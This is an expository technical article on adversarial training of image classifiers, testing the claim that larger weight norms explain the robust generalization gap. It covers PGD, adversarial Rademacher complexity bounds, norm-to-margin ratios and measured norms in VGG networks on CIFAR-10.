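# Weight norms in adversarially trained networks and the robust generalization gap

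## Adversarial training and the robust generalization gap

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, mostly image classifiers, resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. The network learns from copies of the training images, each altered to make the network's current loss as large as possible. A network trained this way often classifies nearly all of the altered training images correctly but fails on about half of the test images when an attacker alters those too. The difference between the two failure rates is the robust generalization gap. One proposed explanation is that adversarial training increases the size of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that mathematical upper bounds on the gap grow with the weights.

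An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it lies very close to an ordinary one, often too close for a person to notice the difference. For images, the usual measure of closeness is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single entry of the input. The perturbation radius ε is the most that the adversary, a hypothetical attacker who knows the network, may change any entry. Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, with a radius of 8/255. This means the adversary may change each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by up to 8. Each image has 3,072 such values, so small changes can add up.

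Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image with correct label y, 𝒟 for the distribution that the images come from, and L for the loss, which is small when the network puts high confidence in the correct class. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization trains the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

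Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves it approximately. It starts from a random point within the radius, computes how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

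The operator Π projects the image back into the allowed region. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, then used the resulting image to update the weights as in ordinary training.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the error rate it measures is a lower bound on the true one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, all at the same radius. The researchers also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a handful of images and found that the losses it reached were tightly clustered. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, though other kinds of attack might.

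### Two generalization gaps

The bound at the centre of the weight-norm explanation comes from Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, and their definitions will serve throughout. For a network f, a loss ℓ and n training examples, the robust risk and the empirical robust risk are

$$\tilde R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),y), \qquad \tilde R_n(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i\le n}\, \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i).$$

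The robust generalization gap is $\tilde R(f) - \tilde R_n(f)$. Setting ε to zero removes both maxima and leaves the ordinary risks $R(f)$ and $R_n(f)$, whose difference $R(f) - R_n(f)$ is the standard generalization gap. If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the robust risk becomes the robust error, the share of inputs that are misclassified under some perturbation within the radius. In practice, a test set replaces the unknown distribution, and PGD approximates the maximum.

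A network with a small robust generalization gap is not necessarily robust. Suppose a network has a robust error of 0% on the training set and 55% on the test set. Its gap is 55 percentage points, but it still classifies 45% of the attacked test images correctly. A network that assigns every image to the same class is useless, yet its gap is zero because, with ten equally common classes, its robust error is 90% on both sets.

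Xiao and colleagues found both kinds of zero-gap failure in experiments with VGG-19, a convolutional image network with 19 layers of weights. After ordinary training, its robust error was 100% on both the training and test sets. When they trained it adversarially with a very strong penalty on large weights, the network failed to learn at all, and both errors were 90%. With adversarial training and a normal penalty, the robust error was 0.02% on the training set and 58.92% on the test set, a gap of 58.90 points. Anyone who reports a smaller gap should say which of the two errors changed.

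The size of the gap depends a good deal on the data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST the network reached about 90% robust accuracy and the gap was small. On CIFAR-10 the network fitted the perturbed training set completely but reached only 47% accuracy on perturbed test images. They also proved that in a simple model with two bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, robust classification can require roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary classification, whatever the learning algorithm. Some of the gap may therefore come from a shortage of data rather than from the weights. The gap also depends on the training method. Xiao and colleagues put more recent methods at around 80% robust accuracy in training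 and 60% in testing. Finally, the gap depends on when in training it is measured. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust test error tends to rise late in a run while robust training loss keeps falling.

### Weight matrices, norms and margins

A fully connected network with l layers computes

$$f(x) = W_l\,\rho(W_{l-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1 x)\cdots)).$$

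Each $W_j$ is a weight matrix, a table of numbers that turns the outputs of one layer into the inputs of the next. The function ρ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

A norm reduces a matrix to a single number for its size, and there are several ways to do it. Take

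$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for $A$ is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. $A$ turns the vector (1, 1), of length √2, into (3, 9), of length √90. This is a factor of √45, or about 6.71, and no vector is stretched by a larger factor. The (1,∞) norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The two rows give 3 and 9, so the norm is 9. If an ℓ∞ attack changes each input to the layer by at most ε, each output of $A$ therefore changes by at most 9ε.

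The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, because it combines all of a matrix's singular values, while the spectral norm is only the largest one. Xiao and colleagues prove bounds for the Frobenius and (1,∞) norms. From here on, "norm" alone means the Frobenius norm.

Such bounds depend on the product of all the layers' norms, so modest differences in the weights can produce large differences in the product. If each of 19 layers has a norm 10% larger in one network than in another, the product is about six times as large.

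The other quantity that matters is the margin, which for a single image is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2 when the first class is correct and −2 when the second is. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) summarises a training set by the 5th percentile of its margins rather than the smallest margin, which a single odd image can determine. Xiao and colleagues also use the 5th percentile, computing the margins of adversarially trained networks on PGD-perturbed images.

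Weight norms mean little without margins, because doubling every weight in a ReLU network changes the norms but not the network's decisions. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, a property that *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) calls non-negative homogeneity. In a three-layer ReLU network, doubling every weight therefore multiplies every score by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 40, 24 and 8. The highest score stays the highest on every input, so the decisions, the error rates and the gap between error rates do not change. The product of layer norms becomes eight times as large, but so does the margin, which grows from 2 to 16. The norm-to-margin ratio (the product of layer norms divided by the margin) is therefore unchanged. The exact factor of $2^l$ for $l$ layers requires a network without bias terms, the constants that many networks add at each layer.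 *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) excludes them from its definition of a network, and the formula above also omits them.

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, the usual cross-entropy loss can approach zero only if the scores keep growing, and the weights grow with them. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the raw weight norm at the end of training mostly reflects how long training ran.

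Dividing a weight norm by the margin removes the effect of overall scale, but the ratio can still change when the function doesn't. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into one hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. For example, if a network's first layer is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and its second layer is the row (1, 1), the product of its Frobenius norms is √2 × √2 = 2. Rescaling one hidden unit in this way raises the product to 10.1. The margin and the gap stay the same, so the norm-to-margin ratio becomes about five times as large. A difference in this ratio between two networks may therefore be partly due to how their weights represent a function rather than what the function does.

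### What a generalization bound guarantees

A generalization bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability over the choice of training examples, the gap of every network in a certain class is at most some number. The number depends on quantities that can be computed without test data, such as the sample size, the depth of the network and its weight norms. A small bound guarantees a small gap, but a network with a larger bound does not necessarily have a larger gap. For example, if two networks have bounds of 60 and 90 points and actual gaps of 40 and 10, both bounds hold, but ranking the networks by their bounds puts them in the wrong order. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that a large complexity value does not imply that a network will generalize badly, only that there is too little information to guarantee that it will generalize well.

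A valid bound can also be too large to be informative. The gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1 (100 percentage points), but Xiao and colleagues report bounds above $10^9$ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. They name this as the main limitation of their work.

A bound can be far too high and still rise and fall with the generalization gap, so looseness alone is not a reason to dismiss these bounds. There is some evidence of such tracking in ordinary training. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on randomly assigned labels, where generalization is impossible, norm-based measures divided by the margin were higher than for networks trained on the true labels. The evidence against tracking is broader. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and found that many norm-based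 measures correlated negatively with the gap, the product of spectral norms very strongly. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, changed only the optimizer for one network and found that its path norm, a measure unaffected by rescaling hidden units, dropped from starting values around $10^5$ to values near $10^{-1}$, while the test error barely changed. None of these networks were adversarially trained, so the results do not settle whether the robust generalization gap follows weight norms. They do show that a theorem connecting a gap to a norm is not enough reason to assume that the gap follows the norm.

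### The explanation as three claims

Xiao and colleagues describe the weight norm as a crucial factor in the robust generalization gap. The explanation behind that description consists of three claims:

1. Adversarial training yields larger weight norms than standard training does.
2. Larger weight norms mean a larger bound on the robust generalization gap.
3. The actual gap follows the bound.

We can test whether adversarial training yields larger weight norms by training the same architecture with and without it and comparing the norms, taking the margin into account. We can prove whether larger norms mean a larger bound from the bound's formula, as long as everything else in it stays fixed. Neither the measurement nor the proof shows that the actual gap behaves as the bound does.

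Comparing adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones is not enough to show that weight norms affect the robust generalization gap. Adversarial training might raise the norms and widen the gap separately, without either affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues warn of this problem in experiments that vary only one or two training settings. Better evidence would come from comparing many adversarially trained networks that differ in several respects, as in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), or from reducing the norms directly and measuring the change in the gap. However, a penalty strong enough to shrink the weights may also stop the network from fitting its training data, and the gap would then close because of the poor fit rather than the smaller norms.

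## How weight norms enter bounds on the robust generalization gap

The proof that larger weight norms give a larger bound starts from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a class of networks is. Take the n training examples and flip a fair coin for each, which gives signs σ₁, …, σₙ equal to +1 or −1. Then look for the network in the class whose losses match the signs best, with high losses on the examples marked +1 and low losses on those marked −1. The complexity is the quality of the best match, averaged over all possible coin flips:

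$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

S is the training sample, h(x, y) is the loss of one network on one example, and ℋ contains one loss function for each network in the class. A class with only one network has complexity 0, because the random plus and minus signs cancel on average. With losses between 0 and 1, the highest complexity is 1/2. A class reaches this maximum if, for every assignment of signs, it contains a network with loss 1 on the examples marked +1 (about half of them) and loss 0 on the others.

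Adversarial Rademacher complexity replaces each loss with the worst loss within the perturbation radius:

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}h(x_i',y_i)\Big]$$

Khim and Loh introduced this quantity in 2018, as did Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, working independently. It bounds the robust generalization gap. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every network f in the class satisfies

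$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\;\le\;2\,\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term allows for an unlucky training sample. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.02, or two percentage points, so the size of the bound depends almost entirely on the complexity. If the complexity is 1/2, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality doesn't constrain the gap.

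The complexity is a property of the whole class of networks. Yin and colleagues note that it matches, up to constant factors, the largest gap of any network in the class. The network that training finds may have a much smaller gap.

### Linear classifiers

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and a linear classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the adversary does the most damage by moving every entry of x by ε in the harmful direction. This lowers the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the Euclidean length of w is at most M, that sum can be as large as M√d, where d is the number of entries in x.

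Yin and colleagues proved that the attack adds at most εM√(d/n) to the complexity. They also proved that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one, and at least a constant fraction of εM√(d/n). Even in this simple case, the form of the bound depends on the norm, because the factor √d disappears if M limits the sum of the absolute weights instead of the Euclidean length.

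Deep networks have no such formula for the worst perturbation, so earlier researchers either studied only networks with one or two layers or replaced the worst-case loss with a substitute that was easier to analyse. A bound for a substitute loss doesn't bound the robust generalization gap itself. Xiao and colleagues gave the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks in a paper first posted in 2022 and published in 2026.

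### Comparing two networks under attack

The usual proofs for deep networks work through the layers in order, treating the earlier layers' outputs on the training images as fixed inputs to the next layer. Under an attack, these inputs are no longer fixed, because the worst perturbation of an image depends on every layer, including the later ones. For example, removing the last layer of a three-layer network generally changes the worst perturbation.

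Xiao and colleagues get around this with what they call an intermediate adversarial example. Take two networks with losses h₁ and h₂, and let x₁ and x₂ be the perturbed versions of the same image that are worst for each. We want to know how far apart the two worst-case losses, h₁(x₁) and h₂(x₂), can be. Suppose that h₁(x₁) is the larger. The loss h₂(x₁) cannot exceed h₂(x₂), because x₂ is the worst point for the second network. Therefore

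$$h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_2)\;\le\;h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_1).$$

The right-hand side compares both networks at the same point, x₁. If h₂(x₂) is larger, the same argument works at x₂. Either way, the two networks' ordinary losses differ at some point within the radius by at least as much as their worst-case losses differ. The argument doesn't require finding x₁ or x₂.

The one-dimensional linear case shows how this leads to a bound. Let the network be $f_w(x)=wx$ with a single weight between −M and M, and take one example x of size |x| = B. Assume that the correct label is +1, so that the adversary wants the lowest score:

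$$g_w(x)=\min_{|x'-x|\le\varepsilon}wx'.$$

Take two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with lowest scores at $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$. If $w_1x_1^*\ge w_2x_2^*$, then

$$w_1x_1^*-w_2x_2^*\;\le\;w_1x_2^*-w_2x_2^*\;=\;(w_1-w_2)\,x_2^*,$$

since $x_1^*$ gives the lowest value of $w_1x'$ and replacing it can only raise the first term. In the opposite case, the same step works at $x_1^*$. Both points have size at most B + ε, so

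$$|g_{w_1}(x)-g_{w_2}(x)|\;\le\;|w_1-w_2|\,(B+\varepsilon).$$

For example, let x = 1, ε = 0.1, $w_1$ = 2 and $w_2$ = −1. The lowest scores are 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and −1 × 1.1 = −1.1. They differ by 2.9, which is below the limit of 3 × 1.1 = 3.3.

Now choose a tolerance ζ and ask how many weights we need so that every function $g_w$ lies within ζ of one that we have chosen. The smallest such number is the covering number. By the inequality above, two functions lie within ζ of each other whenever their weights differ by at most ζ/(B + ε). Each chosen weight therefore takes care of an interval of length 2ζ/(B + ε), and the whole range from −M to M has length 2M. About

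$$\frac{2M}{2\zeta/(B+\varepsilon)}=\frac{M(B+\varepsilon)}{\zeta}$$

weights are enough. With M = 2, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, that is 22 weights, compared with 20 when there is no attack. In this case the attack has the same effect on the count as slightly larger inputs.

For a deep network, Xiao and colleagues choose a finite grid of matrices for each layer, so that every allowed matrix $W_j$ lies within distance $\delta_j$ of a grid matrix. They then compare a network with its grid version at the same adversarial example, replacing one layer at a time. Replacing layer $j$ changes the output by at most $\delta_j$ times the input size times the product of the other layers' norm limits, which is how the product of layer norms enters the proof.

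The bound depends on the number of weights through the size of the grid. A layer with $h_{j-1}$ inputs and $h_j$ outputs has $h_jh_{j-1}$ weights, and its grid needs up to $(3M_j/\delta_j)^{h_jh_{j-1}}$ matrices, where $M_j$ is the limit on the layer's norm. The logarithm of the grid's size is therefore proportional to the number of weights. Dudley's integral, a standard inequality, turns the logarithm of the covering number into a bound on the complexity, in which the number of weights appears under a square root.

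### The bound for deep networks

The first result, Theorem 7 of Xiao and colleagues, concerns fully connected networks with l layers and two classes. If the Frobenius norm of each matrix $W_j$ is at most $M_j$, then

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac{24L_\phi}{\sqrt n}\,\max\{1,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}\}\,(B+\varepsilon)\,L_\rho^{\,l-1}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^l h_jh_{j-1}\log(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^lM_j.$$

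$L_\phi$ is the largest possible change in the loss per unit change in the score. $L_\rho$ is the same quantity for the activation function, and it equals 1 for the ReLU. The attack may change an input by at most ε in the ℓp norm, and B is the largest ℓp norm of any training input. For an ℓ∞ attack on images, B is the largest pixel value. The factor with the maximum converts ℓp norms to Euclidean length, and it is 1 for Euclidean attacks and √d for ℓ∞ attacks.

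Theorem 11 is the version for several classes, and it brings in the margin γ. It uses a loss that is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least γ, and falls in a straight line between the two. This loss changes by at most 2/γ per unit change in the scores, so $24L_\phi$ becomes 48/γ:

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac{48}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\max\{1,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}\}\,(B+\varepsilon)\,L_\rho^{\,l-1}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^l h_jh_{j-1}\log(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^lM_j.$$

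The number of classes is not a separate factor, but it sets the width of the last layer and can affect that layer's norm. With this loss, the inequality compares the robust error on new data with the share of training images whose margin under attack is γ or less. If γ is the 5th percentile of the training margins, that share is about 5%, even when the robust training error is zero.

The theorem requires the limits $M_j$ to be chosen before seeing the data. Xiao and colleagues apply it to a trained network by setting each $M_j$ to the layer's norm after training, which gives the smallest bound that still applies to the network. They also set γ to the margin measured after training. To fully justify choosing these values after training, one proves the bound for a grid of possible limits at once and divides the failure probability δ among them, which adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

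After this step, the part of the bound that depends on the trained network is

$$W=\frac{\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_F}{\gamma},$$

the norm-to-margin ratio. If two networks have the same architecture and the same training set, and face the same attack, every other factor is identical and the network with the larger ratio has the larger bound. This establishes the second of the three claims in the weight-norm explanation, provided that "larger norms" means a larger product relative to the margin. If the margin grows faster than the product, the norms can rise while the bound falls.

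### What the lower bound applies to

One might hope that a better proof could remove the product of norms. Theorem 9 of Xiao and colleagues limits that hope. For some activation function and some dataset, the adversarial complexity of the class is at least a constant times

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{j=1}^lM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof uses the identity as the activation function, so the network is linear. In every layer after the first, it sets all the weights to zero except one, which equals the layer's limit. The network then reduces to a linear function whose weights can be as large as the product of all the limits, and the known result for linear classifiers applies. Apart from constants, the lower bound differs from the upper bound by a factor of $h\sqrt{l\log l}$, where h is the width of the widest layer.

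Yin and colleagues had already proved a lower bound for ReLU networks under ℓ∞ attacks. If the product of the layers' spectral norms may be as large as r, the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times

$$r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

where X is the matrix of training inputs. The dependence on √d therefore also exists for nonlinear networks.

The two lower bounds limit how small a bound a proof can give if it treats all networks below a given norm limit alike. They do not imply that a particular trained network with large norms has a large gap. A network whose weights are all zero belongs to all of these classes, however large the limits are. Its margin is zero on every input, so its loss is always 1 and its gap is zero. A proof that used more information about the networks that training finds could still give a much smaller bound, perhaps one without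 the product of norms.

### The size of the bound on CIFAR-10

We can compute most of the factors in Theorem 11 without training a network. The table gives each factor's value for CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack with radius 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Factor | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 48/√n | 50,000 training images | 0.215 |
| √d | 3,072 colour values per image | 55.4 |
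| B + ε | Largest pixel value plus the radius | 1.03 |
| $L_\rho^{\,l-1}$ | ReLU activation | 1 |
| $\sqrt{\sum_j h_jh_{j-1}\log(3l)}$ | Number of weights and layers | Varies with the architecture |
| $\prod_j\lVert W_j\rVert_F/\gamma$ | Trained weights and margin | Varies with the trained network |

The first four factors multiply to about 12.3. The loss cannot exceed 1, and the complexity cannot exceed 1/2, so the bound is already too large before it accounts for the architecture and the trained weights.

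A very small ratio W could bring the bound back down, but W has a minimum. Each layer can stretch its input by a factor of at most the layer's norm, so a margin cannot exceed √2 times the product of the norms times the length of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has length at most √3,072, or 55.4, so W is at least 1/(√2 × 55.4), or about 0.013.

A small network with one hidden layer of 512 units has about 1.6 million weights, which makes the architecture factor about 1,680. The bound on its complexity is at least 12.3 × 1,680 × 0.013, or about 260, whatever values its weights take. By the same arithmetic, the bound on the gap could fall below 1 only for a network with fewer than six weights.

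The VGG networks in the experiments are much larger and deeper, and their ratios are far above the minimum, so the bounds above $10^9$ that Xiao and colleagues report for them are not due to chance in a single training run. They add that getting smaller norm-based bounds in practice is also an open problem for ordinary training.

Using the (1,∞) norm removes the factor √d from the two-class bound, which reduces the part that doesn't depend on the network from about 6.1 to 0.11. However, Xiao and colleagues found that the product of (1,∞) norms in their trained networks was larger than the product of Frobenius norms, which offsets at least some of this reduction.

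### Removing the factor for width

The number of weights appears in Theorem 11 because the proof builds a grid for every weight matrix. The best bounds for ordinary training avoid this dependence. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) approximated only each layer's outputs on the training data, which takes far fewer matrices. That method seemed unusable for adversarial training because it requires fixed inputs, and an attack changes the inputs.

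*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024; later than the first version of the 2026 paper) adapted it by defining a uniform cover, a finite set of matrices that works for every input X up to a certain size. For every allowed matrix W and every such X, the set contains some W′ for which W′X is close to WX.

Suppose that W has m rows and d columns, and that the absolute values of its entries add up to at most a. Then W is a weighted average of 2dm matrices, each with a single nonzero entry equal to a or −a, since there are dm positions and two signs. An average of k suitably chosen matrices from this list reproduces WX with an error of at most ab/√k, where b is the size of X. To get an error below τ, we need k to be about a²b²/τ². There are at most $(2dm)^k$ such averages, and the logarithm of this number is k log(2dm), so the width and the input dimension appear only inside a logarithm.

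For a ReLU network, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the resulting bound on the gap is

$$\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\prod_{j=1}^l s_j\left(\sum_{j=1}^l\Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $s_j$ bounds the spectral norm of layer j, $a_j$ bounds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and $\tilde B$ is the greatest Euclidean length of an attacked image. Replacing $\tilde B$ with the greatest length of an unattacked image gives an early version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard and robust generalization have nearly the same complexity.

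Width can still matter through $a_j$. If all entries of a 512-by-512 matrix have the same magnitude, their absolute values sum to 512 times the Frobenius norm. The new bound offers the largest improvement when a few large entries dominate each matrix.

The proof's choice of W′ also appears to be circular. The definition of a uniform cover allows W′ to depend on the input X. But in the proof's layer-by-layer argument, X comes from the shared adversarial example, which depends on the approximating network and therefore on W′. The proof doesn't show how to avoid this. The grids in the 2026 paper don't have this problem, because they approximate the matrices themselves and the choice of grid matrix never depends on an input.

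### Spectral norms in place of Frobenius norms

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) uses another route to a robust bound that matches its ordinary counterpart. It adds random noise to a network's weights. If the network's margins hold up under a lot of noise, its exact weights matter less and the bound is smaller. Extending this to attacks requires showing that noise in the weights also has a limited effect on the worst margin within the radius. The argument again compares two networks at the same perturbed input, and the limit on the effect is the same as without an attack, except that B becomes B + ε.

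For Euclidean attacks, the result has the form

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\,\Phi+\log(ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\right),\qquad \Phi=\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_2^2\;\sum_{j=1}^l\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2}.$$

The symbol $\|W_j\|_2$ denotes the spectral norm, and O(·) omits a constant factor. For an ℓ∞ attack, B + ε is multiplied by √d, as in Theorem 11. When ε = 0, the formula becomes the ordinary bound that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved in 2017.

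This bound multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, but the Frobenius norms enter only through a sum, which makes a great difference in deep networks. Suppose each of 19 layers is the 512-by-512 identity matrix, which has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √512, or about 22.6. The product of the Frobenius norms is about $5\times10^{25}$, while the square root of Φ, which replaces that product in the 2023 bound, is about 99.

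The two measures can also rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose both layers of network A are the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and both layers of network B are 2-by-2 matrices with 1.3 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The product of Frobenius norms is larger for A (2 versus 1.69), but the square root of Φ is larger for B (about 2.4 versus 2). A claim that the robust gap follows "the weight norm" therefore needs to specify which norm.

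In 2023, Xiao and colleagues concluded that the extra terms in earlier bounds for networks under attack came from the methods of proof. These terms were absent from the bounds for ordinary training, so they could have explained the difference between the robust and ordinary gaps. For instance, the 2018 bound of Farnia, Zhang and Tse assumes that the gradient of the loss never falls below some minimum κ, and it becomes infinite as κ approaches zero. Xiao and colleagues removed both the assumption and the extra term. In their formula, only the input size, the margin and the weights can differ between the two settings. They consider the weights, relative to the margin, a likely contributor to the larger robust gap. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the bounds alone cannot confirm it.

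The values that Xiao and colleagues computed for VGG-19 networks allow a first comparison. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Gap | Measured gap (percentage points) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 1.13 | $1.33\times10^4$ |
| MNIST | Robust | 9.67 | $3.23\times10^4$ |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 9.21 | $1.34\times10^9$ |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 51.41 | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
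| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 23.61 | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 78.82 | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

Within each dataset, the larger gap has the larger bound, but the two don't increase in proportion. On MNIST the robust gap is 8.6 times the standard gap, while the bound is only 2.4 times as large. On CIFAR-100 the robust gap is 3.3 times the standard gap, while the bound is 49 times as large. Across datasets, a larger gap can have a smaller bound. The robust gap on MNIST is slightly larger than the standard gap on CIFAR-10, but its bound is about 40,000 times smaller.

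## Measured weight norms in standard and adversarially trained networks

The main evidence that adversarial training raises weight norms comes from experiments that Xiao and colleagues report alongside their bound. They trained 88 VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 or 19 weight layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Every network was trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Most runs used weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, with a coefficient of 5×10⁻⁴. At a learning rate of 0.1, this multiplies each weight by 0.99995 before the loss gradient is applied. Xiao and colleagues chose 5×10⁻⁴ because it gave the best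 robust accuracy.

Adversarial training used ℓ∞ PGD with a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, with 20 steps during training and 40 during testing. The margins were 5th percentiles, computed on attacked images only for the adversarially trained networks.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared standard and adversarial training for all four architectures and for training sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images, a total of 20 pairs of networks. The adversarially trained networks consistently had the larger product of Frobenius norms, the smaller margin and therefore the larger norm-to-margin ratio. They also had larger norms on CIFAR-100, and larger (1,∞) norms for VGG-16 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

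These results agree, but the 20 pairs are far from independent tests because they share one family of architectures, one optimizer and one learning-rate schedule. A peculiarity of that setup would show up in all of them.

Xiao and colleagues described their experiments more cautiously in the abstract of the 2022 version, saying only that they studied what the bounds imply in practice and analyzed poor adversarial generalization. They first called the weight norm a crucial factor in the 2026 abstract.

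### How much of the ratio comes from the norms

The norm-to-margin ratio W can rise because the norms grow or because the margin shrinks. Taking logarithms separates the two:

$$\log\frac{W_{\text{adv}}}{W_{\text{std}}}=\sum_{j=1}^{l}\log\frac{\|W_j^{\text{adv}}\|_F}{\|W_j^{\text{std}}\|_F}+\log\frac{\gamma_{\text{std}}}{\gamma_{\text{adv}}}.$$

The sum is the contribution of the norms, and the last term is the contribution of the margins.

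In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plots, the 5th-percentile margins run from roughly 4 to 8.5, so smaller margins can raise the ratio of norm product to margin by a factor of about two at most. The norm products vary much more, from around 10¹² to around 10¹⁵ for VGG-16, although part of that range comes from the size of the training set rather than the training method. If the adversarial product is ten times the standard one and the margin is half as large, the ratio is 20 times as large, and the margin accounts for 23% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If the product is 100 times as large with the same margin, the margin's share drops to 13%.

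Xiao and colleagues also find that margins contribute only modestly. They repeated the comparison with the 1st and 3rd percentiles and found larger margins under standard training each time. The size of the effect depends somewhat on the percentile. At the 1st percentile, the VGG-16 margins range from about 2 to 7, so margins could account for a factor of up to 3.5.

The adversarially trained networks have smaller margins partly because Xiao and colleagues measured only those networks on attacked images, and an attack lowers the margin of almost any image. Using attacked images for both kinds of network wouldn't have helped, because the standard VGG-19 misclassified every training image under attack, so its margins and its ratio would have been negative. Attacked images are the right choice for a bound on the robust gap, but a bound on the standard gap of an adversarially trained network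 should use the margins on unperturbed images. Those margins are larger, so the reported ratio is too high for that purpose.

The product was higher and the margin lower in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard ones. Scaling up the standard networks would have raised both, so the two kinds of network differ in more than overall scale.

The way we compute the norm of a convolutional layer also has little effect when we compare two networks with the same architecture. Such a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The full matrix for the layer contains each weight once for nearly every position, so on a 32-by-32 grid its Frobenius norm is up to 32 times that of the small set of weights. This factor is nearly the same for both networks, so it almost cancels in the comparison.

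### Small differences in each layer

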